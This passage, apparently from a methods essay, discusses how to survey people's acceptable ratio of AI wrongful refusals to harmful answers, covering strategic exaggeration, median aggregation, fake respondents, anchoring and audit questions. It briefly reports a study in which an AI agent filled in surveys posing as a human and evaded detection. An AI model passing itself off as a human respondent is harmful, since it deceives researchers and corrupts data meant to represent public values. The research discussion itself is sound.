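Adaptive procedures can make this worse. Someone who always accepts gets an estimate that looks unusually precise, as does the person who has no threshold. After four answers, an average weighted by precision would count this exaggerator almost nine times as heavily as the ordinary respondent. That ratio falls to about 1.4 if the weights also allow for real differences between people, with a standard deviation of two doublings. A coordinated group that takes part early can also distort later sessions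 if the researcher updates the prior from earlier respondents' answers. The next honest person then starts near 128 and may drift upwards.

Using the median instead of the average removes the motive to exaggerate. In the example, the ten people already have thresholds above the median of 32, so claiming to be at 1,024 does not change the median. They could move it only by pretending to be below it, which would loosen the filter they want to tighten. When everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal, neither individuals nor groups can gain by misreporting their ideal. Economists have studied the median under this condition since Duncan Black's work in the 1940s.

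The condition fails for someone whose answers turn back to "accept" at very high numbers, because that person does not simply want the filter as close as possible to one ideal setting. With several kinds of harm, the developer can take a separate median for each, but a coordinated group can sometimes gain by conceding on one harm to get more on another. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if people can rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, every non-random rule for choosing among them sometimes rewards a false answer, unless one person's ranking always decides.

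A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far people's answers are from it, so it gives no extra weight to a minority with extreme but sincere views. A developer who decides that such views deserve more weight will have to accept some exaggeration.

### Automated respondents

The median protects against people who lie about their threshold, but not against people who take part many times. The table assumes that honest thresholds follow a bell curve with a median of 32 refusals and a standard deviation of two doublings, and that fake respondents accept everything up to 1,024.

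| Share of fake respondents | Increase in the average | Increase in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 39% | 21% |

Language models have made fake respondents more convincing. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in surveys with coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

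Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the case and mix up different risks, though they agree that survey contamination is a serious problem. Rothschild and Barari's group has a conflict of interest, since one member works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

Westwood's agent shows what is possible, but Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, measured more directly how often workers use AI help on surveys. The study matched chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform to 712,930 survey submissions. Of these workers, 68% had used AI help at least once, but it appeared in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Five percent of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

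This is good evidence that AI help was rare on that platform, but the true figure could be higher. People who cheat a lot may be less willing to donate their histories, and ChatGPT histories don't record the use of other AI systems. Two other findings are less reassuring for value questions. Workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the study prohibited it. Half of the assisted submissions involved answers from a limited set of options, like "accept" and "reject", which the platform's AI detector did not cover because it checks only free text.

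Many apparent bots in online surveys are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Litman traced suspicious answers to people in other countries who often spoke little English. These people exchanged advice on getting into paid surveys, and some bought and sold worker accounts.

These two kinds of fake respondent would affect a threshold estimate differently. People who can't read the question may click at random, which makes the spread look large, or agree with everything, which pushes the estimate to the top of the range. An AI agent may give steady, sensible answers, so an adaptive procedure would treat it as an ideal respondent. If many workers used the same model, the survey would partly measure that model's threshold. A developer who trained a new system on the results would then copy the model's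 values into it while believing that they came from the public.

Screening out bogus respondents helps only to some extent. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three methods in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to a national voter file. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method solved the problem, and matching to the voter file increased the error because it removed genuine people. One quality measure was how often people agreed regardless of the question, which is the habit that would do the most damage in a refusal survey.

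A researcher can reduce that damage by reversing the question for a random half of respondents. One half would answer "Would you accept N wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer?" and the other half would answer "Would you allow one harmful answer to avoid N wrongful refusals?" People who say yes to everything then push the estimate up in one half and down in the other. For high-stakes decisions, interviewing a smaller group with confirmed identities may be more useful than surveying a large anonymous sample.

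### Checks on the questioner and the respondent

The simplest check for anchoring is to randomize the starting point. If the average threshold is 64 refusals and γ is 0.1, people who start at 4 refusals will have an average estimate of 49, and people who start at 256 will have an average estimate of 74. The starting points differ by six doublings and the average estimates by 0.6, so the researcher can divide 0.6 by 6 to recover γ = 0.1. The researcher can then correct both averages to 64 if anchoring works as Herriges and Shogren assumed. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 2.24 doublings, as in the earlier example with four ideal questions per person, reliably detecting this difference takes about 220 people in each group.

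Randomising the starting point does not by itself remove anchoring. The anchoring effects average out only if the starting points are spread evenly around the true value, which the researcher doesn't know.

A researcher can run two sequences per person, one starting high and one starting low, to reduce anchoring or to detect it. Switching between them within a session reduces anchoring, because the high and low numbers pull the respondent's answers in opposite directions. To find out whether a person is easy to anchor, the researcher has to run the sequences separately, preferably on different days. In the drift example, one session would end near 32 refusals and the other near 8, a gap of two doublings. If each session has a standard error of half a doubling, the gap is almost three times its standard error. If the person's threshold also varies by one doubling between days, the gap is only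 1.3 times its standard error, so the researcher would have to pool results from several people.

Fixed audit questions are the same for everyone, and the researcher leaves them out when estimating thresholds. They work best in a separate, randomly chosen group that answers only one question, because no earlier number can have influenced the answer. Suppose the true average threshold is 32, with a standard deviation of two doublings between people and a spread of 1, but anchoring has raised the adaptive estimate to 64. The fitted model then predicts that about 64% of people will accept 32 refusals. If 200 people answer only this question, about 50% will accept, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the gap between prediction and result is about four standard errors. The survey on loss aversion checked its surprising result in a similar way, with a single coin toss.

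Audit questions cannot detect bias in the wording, because they share it. The researcher should therefore test more than one version of the wording, ideally including some written by people who want different outcomes. Audit questions would also miss a coordinated group that answers "accept" to every question. Comparing samples recruited in different ways is a better test for coordination, because a campaign is unlikely to reach all of them equally.

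Publishing the rules before the study begins limits how much the developer can manipulate it. The rules should cover the range, the prior, the starting points, the wording, the stopping rule and the method of combining answers. Because a program chooses every question in an adaptive study, anyone with the rules, the random numbers and the anonymised answers can rerun the program and check that it produces the same questions in the same order. The rerun would also show whether any session ended early.

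Publishing the rules also informs people who want to game the survey. In a study with payments, this is a reason to keep the details secret until the study ends. Secrecy offers little protection in a survey that sets a policy, because respondents can accept every offer without knowing the rules. If the developer uses the median, publishing that rule may even help, because respondents can see that exaggerating won't move the result their way.
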